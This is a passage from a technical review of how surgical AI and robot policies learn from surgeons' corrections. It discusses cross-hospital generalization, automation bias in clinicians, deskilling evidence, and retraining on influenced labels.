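| Kim and colleagues | Staged recoveries and corrections in words | How to recover, and when to try | 5,155 recoveries, plus someone to watch the robot and correct it |
| Karimi and colleagues | Rankings of attempts | Which situations are better | Thousands of comparisons, plus a simulator |
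| Ng and colleagues | Success, failure or emergency stop | When not to advance | 63 supervised attempts before Gen4, after 16 emergency stops |

A correction in words carries more information than the other labels people gave to the robots' attempts. One of 18 equally likely corrections conveys about 4.2 bits and applies to a particular moment. A ranking of two whole attempts conveys at most 1 bit. An outcome with three possible values conveys at most 1.6 bits about one attempt, and the robot or its developers still have to find the moment where the attempt went wrong.

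The staged recoveries contain much more, because they record the complete movement. They account for about 6.8 hours of the ImitateCholec recordings, not counting the time spent preparing the tissue and setting up each error. That seems a reasonable amount of time to spend on a robot that has to recover six times per operation, but the total would rise quickly if every new operation needed its own set of staged failures.

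Outcome labels take the least effort to give, but they require the robot to fail, which is acceptable on a phantom but could be disastrous in a patient. Ranking old recordings avoids this, although training a policy on the resulting reward still takes a lot of trial and error. Verbal corrections fit surgery best because a surgeon can give them before a small error becomes serious, but the surgeon has to notice the error in time.

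The researchers in these experiments were watching for failures, often with a hand on the controls or an emergency stop. Most of the errors were visible, such as a missed grasp or a sudden lunge. Surgeons may watch less closely in routine use, so their feedback may be less reliable.

### A learned policy in living animals

*From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* (2026) also tested a learned policy, this time in four live rabbits. The robot used electrosurgery to remove the appendix and completed the task in three of them. In the fourth, a safety mechanism stopped a robot arm during the handover, before the policy had moved it. The researchers believe this was the first time a learned policy had fired an electrosurgical instrument in a living animal.

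The policy was in control for only 34.2, 16.8 and 14.7 seconds in the three successful cases, and it fired the instrument for 10.8 seconds in total. Throughout that day, the robot kept the instruments within 0.84 mm of the fixed point where they should pivot as they enter the body. It would have stopped at 5 mm. The results are encouraging for a first test, but they come from one attempt per animal on a single day.

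The policy learned from a surgeon's demonstrations with instruments that recorded their own movements. The experiment is therefore evidence for imitation in living tissue, not for learning from corrections. Adding dataset aggregation would be harder to justify in live animals, because it means letting a partly trained policy make mistakes with a hot instrument so that someone can correct them.

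## When the operation differs from the training cases

SRT-H's developers could leave out gallbladders with abnormal anatomy, but a hospital has to treat patients who have them. When a model is used at a new hospital, the instruments, surgeons and habits are also different. Training on corrections could adapt the model to these differences, but only if surgeons there use the system enough to supply them.

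### Gastric bypass in Strasbourg and Bern

In a gastric bypass, the surgeon makes a small pouch from the top of the stomach and joins it to the small bowel. Lavanchy, Ramesh and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in multi-centric generalization*, measured how well step recognition carries over between two hospitals that perform this operation. They collected 70 videos from Strasbourg and 70 from Bern, and two surgeons labelled them all using the same list of 12 phases and 46 steps. At each hospital, 40 videos were for training, 10 for validation and 20 for testing. These are the results for the stronger of the two models that the researchers moved between hospitals:

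| Test hospital | Training videos | Phase accuracy | Step accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strasbourg | Strasbourg | 90.2% | 77.8% |
| Strasbourg | Bern | 64.4% | 44.9% |
| Strasbourg | Both | 90.2% | 78.0% |
| Bern | Bern | 85.3% | 67.5% |
| Bern | Strasbourg | 72.4% | 49.0% |
| Bern | Both | 85.6% | 67.7% |

A model trained at the other hospital was 13 to 26 percentage points worse at recognising phases, and 19 to 33 points worse at recognising steps, than one trained locally. Training a joint model on videos from both hospitals removed this loss. According to the paper's abstract, the joint model performed "beyond the level" of models trained at a single hospital, but accuracy rose by at most 0.3 points. F1 scores rose by one or two points in Strasbourg and fell by about as much in Bern. Adding the other hospital's videos doubled the training set and produced a single model that worked at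 both hospitals, but it did almost nothing for accuracy at home.

The two hospitals perform the operation differently. Surgeons in Strasbourg, unlike those in Bern, routinely divide the omentum, an apron of fat that hangs from the stomach, and close two gaps in the tissue that supports the bowel. The average video has 33 steps and lasts 111 minutes in Strasbourg, compared with 27 steps and 73 minutes in Bern. The instruments, lighting and patients may also make the images look different.

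Lavanchy and colleagues don't separate these causes, but their simpler model classifies one frame at a time, so an unfamiliar order of steps can't affect its predictions. Its phase accuracy still fell by 25 points in Strasbourg and 18 in Bern when the training videos came from the other hospital. Much of the loss therefore probably comes from how the images look, or from how often each phase occurs.

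Steps in the Bern videos were harder to predict, even for the model trained there, and the labels may be part of the reason. In an earlier study by some of the same researchers, *Proposal and multicentric validation of a laparoscopic Roux-en-Y gastric bypass surgery ontology*, human annotators agreed on the step 78.4% of the time in videos from Bern and 86.6% in videos from Strasbourg. Each hospital's own model scored about 10 points below the annotators' agreement rate for that hospital.

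### From recognition to prediction

These results are about recognition, so they are only indirect evidence about prediction. It is reasonable to apply them to prediction, because a predictor that misidentifies the current step starts from the wrong point. A predictor also learns which step usually comes next. One trained in Strasbourg would often predict "divide the omentum" after the surgeon had made the pouch, which would often be wrong in Bern.

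Sharma, Nwoye and colleagues (2025) make a similar criticism of Boels and colleagues' forecasting model in *State-Change Learning for Prediction of Future Events in Endoscopic Videos*. They argue that the model handles unfamiliar variations less well because it uses the probabilities of moving from one phase to another in its training videos.

No published study seems to have trained a step predictor at one hospital and tested it at another. Sharma and colleagues came closest. They predicted how soon the next phase or step would begin in the Strasbourg and Bern videos, using models first trained on gallbladder removal. But they fine-tuned the models on bypass videos from both hospitals, so they tested transfer between operations rather than between hospitals.

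Such a test would need a fair scoring method. In *Beyond Trajectory Similarity*, Li, Yuan and colleagues (2026) had two surgeons write rules for valid sequences of steps in a gastric bypass. Under these rules, the surgeon may divide the omentum before making the pouch, but must clamp the bowel before injecting dye to test the new join for leaks. Otherwise, the dye can escape downstream and make the leak test useless.

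The researchers then checked whether common scores could distinguish 191 valid sequences from 199 invalid ones. Edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one sequence into another, accepted only 18.8% of the valid sequences. A score based on the relative order of steps accepted 93.2% of them but rejected only 17.1% of the invalid ones. An ordinary accuracy score could therefore make a predictor from another hospital look worse than it is, or miss a dangerous mistake. The rules are better for finding unsafe plans, but they set only a minimum standard, so surgeons in Bern might still dislike a plan that passes.

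Surgeons also find it hard to predict what a colleague will do. *SUPR-GAN*, a 2021 paper on forecasting surgical phases, includes a survey of 16 surgeons who ranked three possible continuations of an operation. Only 53.3% of their answers identified the step that came next.

### Surgeons, equipment and rare events

A model trained on one surgeon's operations can be less accurate on other surgeons' operations. ReachMD's news summary *AI System Identifies Surgical Phases in Robot-Assisted Prostatectomy Across Multiple Surgeons* (2025) describes a model that researchers at Keio University trained on 65 prostate removals by one surgeon. It recognised phases with 93% accuracy in 16 more operations by the same surgeon, but with 83% accuracy in 21 operations by five other surgeons. The researchers attribute the drop to differences in the order in which surgeons performed the steps and in how they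 used the camera.

Accuracy dropped more in a study where the robot changed. *Developing an artificial intelligence model for phase recognition in robot-assisted radical prostatectomy* (2025) describes a model trained on 75 operations with the hinotori, a Japanese surgical robot. Its accuracy was 90% on hinotori videos and 64% on 25 operations with the da Vinci. Differences in surgical technique may explain some of the drop, unless the same surgeons worked in the same way on both robots. The researchers also mapped which parts of the image the model used, and found that it relied more on the anatomy than on the instruments. If so, the different instruments can't easily explain the drop, although differences in the camera image might.

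The effect of anatomy is harder to isolate, because patients at different hospitals also have different surgeons. The tissue-pulling robot described earlier gives better evidence, since it nearly always failed when the grasp, the tissue shape or the target was unfamiliar.

Local technique can vary a lot even within one country. In *Surgical workflow analysis for Surgomics and context-aware assistance*, Brandenburg, Schulze and colleagues studied 36 robotic removals of the oesophagus, 12 from each of three German hospitals. The median operation lasted 195 minutes in Mainz and 374 in Heidelberg. Their model recognised phases with 87.2% accuracy overall, but they always trained it on videos from all three hospitals, so this doesn't show how accurate it would be at a fourth.

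Brandenburg and colleagues also ask for more training cases with deviations and adverse events. Ordinary data collection finds few of these. If a complication occurs in 1 of 200 operations, there is a 67% chance that 80 training videos contain no example of it (0.995⁸⁰). Average accuracy would also barely show the problem, because a model that failed completely in every operation with the complication would lose at most half a percentage point.

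### A robot that follows the suture

Robot policies can fail because of changes unrelated to the patient. In *Imitation Learning for Robot Assistance in Open Surgery*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a cheap robot arm to assist with stitching by grasping the loose thread and pulling it taut. One operator gave all 160 demonstrations on a silicone pad surrounded by a blue surgical drape.

The researchers compared four policies. They trained ACT, which predicts short sequences of movements, and a diffusion policy from scratch. SmolVLA and the much larger π0 had already learned from other data, including images and text. Each policy made 20 attempts per setting, and an attempt succeeded if the robot grasped the thread:

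| Policy | Both cameras, blue drape | Arm camera only | Side camera only | Both cameras, no drape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | 50% | 20% | 40% | 10% |
| Diffusion policy | 65% | 40% | 20% | 10% |
| SmolVLA | 65% | 40% | 10% | 40% |
| π0 | 75% | 45% | 15% | 50% |

The researchers trained a separate model for each camera arrangement, so the camera results show how much information each view provides and are not evidence about distribution shift. The robots made more depth errors without the side camera and more left-right errors without the arm camera.

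Removing the drape exposed a cluttered table that none of the policies had seen in training. ACT and the diffusion policy almost stopped working. The success rates of SmolVLA and π0 each fell by 25 percentage points, although with 20 attempts per setting, neither drop is statistically significant (p is about 0.2 by Fisher's exact test). Pretraining seems to help, but a policy that fails half the time when the drape is removed is not ready for an operating room.

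A surgeon would notice some of these failures sooner than others. The diffusion policy made no coherent attempt in 90% of trials without the drape. ACT usually still reached for the thread but misjudged the depth, so its motion might look normal until the gripper closed without catching the thread.

In a live trial, π0 helped a surgeon place 25 stitches in the silicone and did its part correctly for 23 of them. Here the surgeon could nudge the thread a few millimetres towards the gripper, as surgeons do with human assistants. This helps the operation but makes the training data worse, because a log of serious corrections would contain only the two failures and none of the small errors that the surgeon made up for.

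### When one hospital supplies most of the corrections

Retraining on corrections can create a shift separate from the one that a robot's mistakes cause. A surgeon who uses the system every day supplies far more corrections than one who uses it once a month, so the training data gradually reflects more of the habits of the most frequent users.

Suppose hospitals A and B share a model, which makes 900 predictions at A and 100 at B. In 80% of situations, surgeons at both hospitals would take the same next step, and the model predicts it correctly. In the other 20%, surgeons at A always divide the omentum and surgeons at B always go straight on to the next phase. The model's input doesn't distinguish the hospitals, and it was first trained on equal numbers of videos from each. In these situations, it therefore gives each option a probability of 50% and is right half the time.

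Surgeons correct every wrong prediction, which means 90 corrections from A and 10 from B. The developers then retrain the model on all 1,000 responses. It now gives A's option a probability of 90% in the disputed situations and therefore always displays it. For the next 1,000 predictions, the errors are:

| | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital A, 900 predictions | 90 wrong (10%) | 0 wrong (0%) |
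| Hospital B, 100 predictions | 10 wrong (10%) | 20 wrong (20%) |
| Total | 100 wrong (10%) | 20 wrong (2%) |

Overall accuracy rises from 90% to 98%, while the error rate at B doubles. If surgeons at B then use the system less, they will supply an even smaller share of the next round of corrections.

The harm occurs only if the model can't distinguish the hospitals. Lavanchy and colleagues' joint model did well at both hospitals, perhaps because it could identify the hospital from the images. But each hospital supplied the same number of training videos, so the result doesn't show how a model would perform with a 90:10 split. Two surgeons who share an operating room and a camera would also be harder to distinguish than two hospitals.

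Difficult operations can be missing from the log for a similar reason. Suppose the model is right 95% of the time in ordinary operations and 60% in difficult ones, which are a tenth of the total. If surgeons switch it off for the difficult ones, the logged accuracy will be 95% instead of 91.5%. Worse, the developers will get no corrections from the operations in which the model is least accurate. Keeping it running in shadow mode would still give them labels from these operations.

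### Testing each hospital separately

The simplest safeguard is to report accuracy for each hospital. *Improving External Prediction in New Clusters with Mixed-Effects Models* (2026) calculates the error within each hospital, then weights all hospitals equally so that a large one can't dominate. In the example with A and B, the equally weighted error rate is 10% both before and after retraining. This average removes the apparent improvement but also hides the harm to B, so developers would need to look at each hospital's error rate too.

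Few researchers test their models at several outside hospitals. *Generalisable prediction model of surgical case duration* (2025) cites a review that found only about 13% of studies of machine learning around surgery had done so. *Surg-R1* (2026) is an exception. Its test videos of gallbladder removal came from three hospitals in China and one in France. Privacy rules prevented the researchers from uploading the outside videos to cloud services, so they could compare only models that ran on their own computers.

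Small test sets are another limitation. In Bern, the standard deviation of step accuracy across videos was about 13 points, so 20 test videos give the average only to within about 6 points either way. A test set of that size can detect the 19-point loss from using Strasbourg's model, but it could easily miss a 3-point decline after retraining.

### Weighting and local models

Developers could give each response from B nine times the weight of one from A. The two hospitals would then count equally, which would bring B's error rate back down to 10% but raise A's from zero to 10%. Weighting alone can't satisfy both hospitals if the model can't tell them apart.

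It also makes training noisier. A common measure of how much information weighted data contains is the effective sample size,

(Σw)² / Σw²,

where w is the weight of each response. With 900 weights of 1 and 100 weights of 9, this is 1,800² / 9,000, or 360. The 1,000 responses would be worth only about as much as 360 equally weighted ones. If one enthusiastic surgeon supplied most of B's responses, weighting would also multiply that surgeon's habits by nine.

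Telling the model which hospital it is in would completely solve the problem in the example. A mixed-effects model does something like this by combining a shared formula with an adjustment for each hospital. But the adjustment can't be estimated for a hospital that isn't in the training data, so *Improving External Prediction in New Clusters with Mixed-Effects Models* uses only the shared formula there. The model for case duration was built without the surgeon and the hospital so that it would work elsewhere. Leaving them out makes sense when a model has to work on its first day in a new hospital, but less sense once local corrections start to arrive.

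A separate model for each hospital avoids the conflict but has less data, the same trade-off as with models fitted to one surgeon. Hospital B's model would have 100 responses instead of 1,000, which makes the random error in an estimated frequency about 3.2 times as large (√10). A situation that comes up once in 100 responses would appear about ten times in the pooled data but only about once in B's.

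The bypass results suggest that 40 videos can be enough for a local model to match a joint one. However, 40 videos of average length from Bern contain about 49 hours of surgery, and surgeons had labelled all of it. Pretraining may reduce the local data needed. With 64 demonstrations, the pretrained model π0 grasped the thread in 65% of attempts, the same rate as the diffusion policy with all 160.

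A simpler option is to keep the model and adjust only its thresholds. *SurgStreamer* (2026) describes software that monitors surgical video for events the user has asked about. The researchers moved the part that decides when to respond from gallbladder removal to pituitary surgery. It scored 0.372 with its old thresholds and 0.397 after recalibration on three pituitary operations. The second score matched that of a version trained on pituitary surgery. But the researchers had already retrained the part that recognises the instruments, so the move required more than recalibrating the thresholds.

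### Declining to predict

A model could also give no prediction when a case appears unlike its training cases. *Machine Learning Based Prediction of Surgical Outcomes in Chronic Rhinosinusitis* (2026), a study of sinus surgery, proposes this as future work, along with conformal prediction, which outputs a set of possible answers instead of one.

To use conformal prediction for surgical steps, developers would run the model on past cases that it hadn't trained on. They would note the probability it gave to the correct step in each case and find the value that 90% of these probabilities reach or exceed. If that value is 0.25, the software would list every step with a probability of at least 0.25 in a new case. For example, if the model gave clipping 0.6, dissection 0.3 and coagulation 0.1, the software would list clipping and dissection. It could then withhold a recommendation because the list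 has more than one step.

If new cases resemble the past ones, the list will include the right step about 90% of the time. This guarantee no longer holds when new cases differ from past ones, and those are the cases in which the system is meant to decline to predict. The guarantee also applies only to the average across all cases. If 90% of cases come from hospital A and the rest from hospital B, the lists could include the right step 93% of the time at A and only 60% at B, and the overall figure would still be about 90%. Calibrating separately at B would fix this, but B has fewer cases to calibrate on.

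Low probabilities are also an unreliable sign of an unfamiliar case, because a model can assign a high probability to a wrong step. The tissue-pulling robot's failure detector wasn't perfect either. A model that often declines to predict at B is of little use to B's surgeons, who may switch it off. Whenever the model declines, the software should at least record what the surgeon does next, since those are the cases the training data lacks.

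## How often clinicians accept a wrong suggestion

The calculations for the patented robot assumed that surgeons accept 50% or 75% of wrong predictions (the false acceptance rate, a). Most measurements of this rate come from radiology, where researchers can show many doctors the same images and decide in advance which suggestions will be wrong.

### Twelve wrong suggestions among 40 mammograms

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the BI-RADS scale, where 1 and 2 mean benign and 4 and 5 mean suspected cancer. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

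AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* (2023) gives the average experience of each group. The last column of the table follows from the results:

| Radiologists | Average experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong | Highest possible a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 2.8 years | 79.7% | 19.8% | 80.2% |
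| Moderately experienced | 5.4 years | 81.3% | 24.8% | 75.2% |
| Very experienced | 15.2 years | 82.3% | 45.5% | 54.5% |

When the suggestion was wrong, even radiologists with 15 years of experience gave the wrong rating more than half the time. Inexperienced radiologists did worse and were the most likely to follow a suggestion that was too high.

These percentages measure accuracy, and the share of wrong ratings is only an upper limit on the false acceptance rate, a. A radiologist who accepts a wrong suggestion gives a wrong rating, but a radiologist who rejects it can also give a different wrong rating. For example, if the suggestion is 5 and the right answer is 2, a radiologist who answers 3 is wrong but hasn't accepted the suggestion.

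The drop in accuracy also overstates the harm from wrong suggestions, because right suggestions probably helped. Suppose inexperienced radiologists would get 60% of ratings right on their own. Wrong suggestions would then have lowered their accuracy by 40 percentage points, not 60, and right suggestions would have raised it by 20. But a wrong rating adds a wrong label to the training data whether or not the suggestion caused it.

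*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates on Clinical Decision-Making in Breast Imaging* uses a more direct measure. In this simulation with residents, a response counts as automation bias only if it matches the wrong suggestion. Anyone testing a surgical system should use this measure.

In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for bulging brain arteries in the same 20 scans with and without AI, which isolates the effect of its suggestions. In some scans, the AI marked harmless structures. Inexperienced readers rated these scans as unremarkable 19 times out of 30 without AI, but only 7 times with the false markings. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19. The groups were small, but the result suggests that some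 experts can disregard false markings completely.

Clinicians may find an AI's error harder to resist when the error is a missing alarm. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a study in which the median share of cancers that readers found fell from 71% to 39% when the AI had missed the cancer. The readers also looked at these cancers less often and for less time. This is worrying for a design like the patented robot's, because a surgeon might look less carefully when no low-confidence prompt appears.

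### Why surgeons might do better or worse

A surgeon usually has a plan before seeing a prediction, whereas a radiologist opens a new mammogram with no opinion about it. The surgeon can also see the tissue move and sometimes feel it resist. Both advantages should make wrong suggestions easier for surgeons to notice. But a surgeon can accept a robot's action by doing nothing, while the radiologists had to enter a rating for every mammogram.

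How often a system is wrong also matters. In the mammogram experiment, 30% of the later suggestions were wrong, so an attentive radiologist had a fair chance of becoming suspicious. A system that is wrong once in 50 steps gives its user far fewer chances to notice a problem. Radiologists in experiments may also be more alert because they expect to find something. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) set out to study this effect, using a set of mammograms in which half the women had cancer. In ordinary screening, the share is well under 1%.

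### Surgeons judging written advice

*Blinded two-phase evaluation of large language models in complex cardiac surgery* (Leon, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested surgeons directly, though with written cases. Three senior heart surgeons wrote 15 scenarios and a reference answer for each. Five language models, including GPT-4 and the later reasoning model o1, responded to the scenarios. Five other senior surgeons judged every response on ten yes-or-no criteria, such as patient safety. They then saw the reference answers and could revise their judgements.

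They changed 7.57% of all ratings from favourable to unfavourable and 2.59% the other way, so the surgeons had more often been too generous than too harsh. The 7.57% is a share of all 3,750 ratings, including those of good answers, so it is not a false acceptance rate.

The patient-safety ratings allow a better estimate. After the revisions, 49.3% of these ratings were unfavourable, and 9.46% had changed from favourable to unfavourable. The surgeons had therefore initially approved about 19% (9.46/49.3) of the answers they finally judged unsafe. This is much lower than the upper limits for the radiologists, but the tasks are very different.

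Even the 19% depends on treating the revised ratings as correct. Agreement among the five surgeons was barely better than chance, with a kappa of 0.08 before they saw the reference answers and 0.13 afterwards (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Some surgeons may have revised a reasonable judgement because the reference answer came from senior colleagues, which would be another kind of anchoring.

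Leon and colleagues consider the pattern consistent with automation bias. Their design can't establish that, as they partly acknowledge, because the surgeons didn't answer the scenarios before reading the models' answers. A surgeon who approved a wrong answer might have trusted its fluent prose or already had the same wrong idea.

Surgeons missed some of the models' errors. In one scenario, the models had to choose the size of a ring that surgeons sew around a leaking heart valve. The reference answer was 36–38 mm, but four of the five models recommended 30–32 mm after a methodical series of steps. The surgeons later changed 27.2% of their ratings for this scenario from favourable to unfavourable. In another scenario, a patient whose circulation was failing after heart surgery needed more fluid, but GPT-4 recommended a drug that removes fluid in the middle of an otherwise largely correct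 analysis.

A predicted step such as "clip the cystic duct" comes without an explanation, so surgeons can't be swayed by polished prose, but they also have no reasoning to check.

*Artificial Intelligence and the Ethical Foundations of Cardiothoracic Surgery*, a review by Leivaditis, Mulita and colleagues (2026), calls this study the first direct evidence from the specialty on how surgeons and AI interact. None of these experiments gave a surgeon wrong advice during an operation, so we can't use them to estimate *a* for the operating room. According to *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, nobody has yet tested sonographers with deliberately wrong suggestions during a live scan either.

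### Rejecting correct advice

Leivaditis and colleagues describe an experiment in which 40 clinicians diagnosed knee ligament injuries in 200 cases. AI raised their average accuracy from 87.2% to 96.4%. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the remaining errors, or about 1.6% of all diagnoses. Distrusting every suggestion would have prevented those errors, but the clinicians would also have lost the good advice that made them more accurate overall.

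Doctors can also fail to benefit from a model that outperforms them. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviews a randomised trial in which physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning, those without it scored 74%, and GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians must have overlooked, rejected or never obtained many of the answers the model could give.

In the mammogram experiment, the least experienced radiologists rejected 20.3% of correct suggestions, the middle group 18.7%, and the most experienced 17.7%. These are the rates of wrong ratings when the suggestion was right, because a radiologist could then be wrong only by not following it. They directly measure b, the share of correct predictions that the user stops, which the earlier calculation put at only 2%.

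A value of b that high would make rejections surprisingly poor training data. Suppose a model makes 1,000 predictions, of which 100 are wrong, and surgeons respond like the very experienced radiologists:

- They reject 17.7% of the 900 correct predictions, or about 159.
- They reject between 46 and all 100 of the wrong ones.

Between 61% and 78% of the rejected predictions would then be correct. This share rises as the model improves, because there are fewer wrong predictions to reject. A developer who treated every rejection as proof of an error would mostly be teaching the model to avoid correct steps.

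Surgeons probably wouldn't reject that many correct steps, since "clip" and "cut" are harder to confuse than neighbouring BI-RADS ratings. But they do disagree about when to stop dissecting and place a clip, as the gallbladder cases showed. If they rejected 2% of correct predictions and 50% of wrong ones (b = 2%, a = 50%), about a quarter of their rejections (18 of 68) would still be mistakes.

### Does a better robot get better corrections?

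The quality of the feedback can also depend on how well the robot usually performs. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which 60 people supervised a robot arm that placed coloured shapes in matching holes. Each person watched 64 attempts and could push the arm towards a different hole. For half of the participants, the robot was on course to succeed in 75% of attempts, and for the other half, in 25%. The participants believed the robot was learning from their corrections, but it followed a script.

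The researchers also varied how easy it was to tell which target the robot was moving towards. Legible motion exaggerates the direction of travel so that an observer can guess the target early. Predictable motion takes the short, efficient path, and illegible motion starts out towards the wrong targets.

Wang and colleagues report that people failed to correct 11.3% of the poor robot's failures but only 2.8% of the competent robot's. The researchers had expected the reverse, because they thought people would trust the competent robot more. People also made unnecessary corrections to 9.8% of the competent robot's successes, compared with 2.0% of the poor robot's. The researchers suggest that people gave the poor robot the benefit of the doubt and held the competent one to a higher standard.

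However, these rates conflict with others in the same paper. Each person with the poor robot saw 48 failures and 16 successes. A person who missed 11.3% of the failures would leave about 5 failures and at most 16 successes uncorrected. Failures would then make up about a quarter of the uncorrected attempts, but the paper reports 4.1%.

The numbers fit much better if the two labels were accidentally swapped. People would then have missed 4.1% of the poor robot's failures, about 2 of 48, and those 2 would make up about 11% of the attempts they left alone. They would have missed a larger share of the competent robot's failures, 7.1%, as the researchers first expected and as automation bias predicts. The rates for unnecessary corrections may have the same problem. If so, 9.8% and 2.0% are shares of all corrections, and the competent robot's 9.8% is higher largely because it makes fewer mistakes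 that need correcting.

Until someone checks the original data, the experiment is weak evidence about whether people miss more failures when a robot is competent. Its timing results don't depend on these labels. With legible motion, people corrected the competent robot after 13.6 seconds on average and the poor one after 14.8 seconds. Early corrections are safer, but they can interrupt a movement that would have succeeded.

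Legibility had no significant effect on how accurately people judged when to correct the robot. With only ten people in each combination of competence and motion, the experiment could have missed a modest effect. Still, designers of surgical robots shouldn't assume that a clearer animation of the next action will help surgeons catch more errors.

More forceful corrections generally came with more precise placement, but the correlation was weak, so giving them much more weight in training would be hard to justify.

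### Whether the corrector stays skilled

A surgeon who rarely performs a step without help may become worse at noticing when the help is wrong. The best-known evidence for this kind of skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen.

Budzyń et al. (2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI software. They looked only at examinations done without AI, 795 in the three months before the centres introduced the software and 648 in the three months after. The share in which the doctor found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

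If exposure to AI caused the drop, the effect on surgical feedback could be large. If surgeons' ability to spot wrong predictions fell by the same proportion, about 21%, a false acceptance rate of 50% would rise to about 61%. With a model error rate of 10%, surgeons would then intervene in 3.9% of steps instead of 5%, with no change in the model.

But the study compared two periods and did not randomly assign doctors to AI exposure. Computer scientist Catherine Menon said only that the data "might potentially indicate" a loss of skill (Science Media Centre, *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*). Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warned that other factors might have influenced the findings (Science Media Centre Spain, *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills*, 2025). A different mix of patients or a heavier workload, for instance,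 could lower detection.

A later Norwegian trial found no loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They counted examinations that found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
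|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they were using it. Neither group's results after using AI differed significantly from its results before. However, the confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, which is nearly as large as the fall in the Polish study.

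Pedersen and colleagues note that the Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients during the months when their unaided detection was lower, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Any loss of skill might therefore be temporary. Another possible explanation is that the experienced Norwegian doctors never relied on the software much, since it didn't measurably change what they found.

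A surgeon who uses a prediction system every week is in the same position as the Polish doctors, so a temporary loss of skill would still affect the feedback for as long as the system is in use. But the evidence for any loss is limited, and learning with AI may even help. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), a retrospective study of six doctors, found better results in later independent examinations by doctors who had trained with AI. In heart surgery, the review *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Surgery and Surgical Training* (Velicki, Milovancev and colleagues, 2026) concludes that nobody has established that AI erodes manual skill.

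Hospitals could check for the problem by regularly testing surgeons without showing them predictions. If their performance declined, developers would have a reason to doubt the newer acceptances, regardless of the intervention rate.

### Committing to an answer first

Surgeons might accept fewer wrong suggestions if they named the next step before seeing the prediction. Sánchez describes forming one's own hypothesis first as part of well-judged reliance on AI, but he presents this as a concept, not a tested remedy.

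Recording surgeons' answers before they see the model's prediction would make the training data much easier to interpret, even if it didn't change their decisions. Suppose the model predicts "clip" and two surgeons accept, one who had already said "clip" and one who had said "dissect". An ordinary log would contain two identical acceptances. With the first answers recorded, the developers would know that one surgeon had agreed independently and that the other case needed a review. The first answers would also be labels that the model had not influenced.

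Asking surgeons to name the next step every time would be tiresome, but asking before a random 5% of steps might be tolerable. Surgeons who teach already talk constantly during operations, so naming the next step aloud would be little extra work. Asking would work less well with a robot that is already moving, because the surgeon may have only a second or two to respond.

### Showing uncertainty

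AuntMinnie reports that Dratsch suggests displaying the system's confidence. A general warning probably isn't enough. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes research on chest X-rays in which clinicians were told that the system was unreliable, but not which suggestions to doubt, and still followed wrong advice.

A confidence score for each prediction is more specific, but it can make the most dangerous errors worse, because a clinician who sees 98% beside a wrong prediction has more reason to accept it. Velicki and colleagues also point out that a probability with two decimal places can look more certain than the data behind it.

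Software could instead hide the suggestions most likely to mislead. Based on the knee ligament experiment, this would reduce automation bias by an estimated 41.7%. Since automation bias caused errors in about 1.6% of diagnoses, that would prevent errors in about 0.7% of diagnoses at best. The software would also have to hide some correct suggestions, which could cancel out part of the gain. A new trial would have to confirm that clinicians do better when the software hides those suggestions.

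### Training on failures

The radiologists in the mammogram experiment began with ten correct suggestions, which encourages trust in a system but is poor preparation for catching its mistakes. Training could include wrong suggestions from the start. Velicki and colleagues propose simulations with incorrect prompts, failing devices and disagreements between the software and the surgeon's findings, but they haven't tested whether these help.

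General training in AI doesn't seem to be enough to stop clinicians from accepting wrong suggestions. Sánchez describes a trial in which a model's wrong advice misled physicians who had completed AI literacy training. All the physicians in the trial had this training, so the trial doesn't show whether the training reduced the problem.

Practice with actual failures has a little more support. In the robot experiment, participants missed more failures in the first half of the session than in the second. But they may have improved because they were getting used to the task, and they saw obvious mistakes in at least a quarter of attempts. A surgeon whose system fails once in 50 steps would get much less practice from routine use, so simulator sessions would have to supply most of it. The sessions should use errors from the model's current version, since surgeons who have learned to catch an old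 version's mistakes may not recognise a new one's.

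## Retraining on answers the model has influenced

Even well-prepared surgeons will accept some wrong predictions, and the software will record each one as a correct answer. A model retrained on that record can learn these mistakes and repeat them. If surgeons accept them again, the next version will be trained on even more examples of them.

The most detailed evidence on this kind of label contamination comes from simulations of hospital models that predict death. The results are early, and the simulations involved no clinicians.

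### Predicted deaths that become recorded deaths

In *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020) trained models to predict deaths among intensive care patients from 47 features, including heart rate, blood pressure and laboratory results. They used the records of 31,269 patients, about 10% of whom died, from MIMIC-IV, a Boston hospital's database covering 1996 to 2019.

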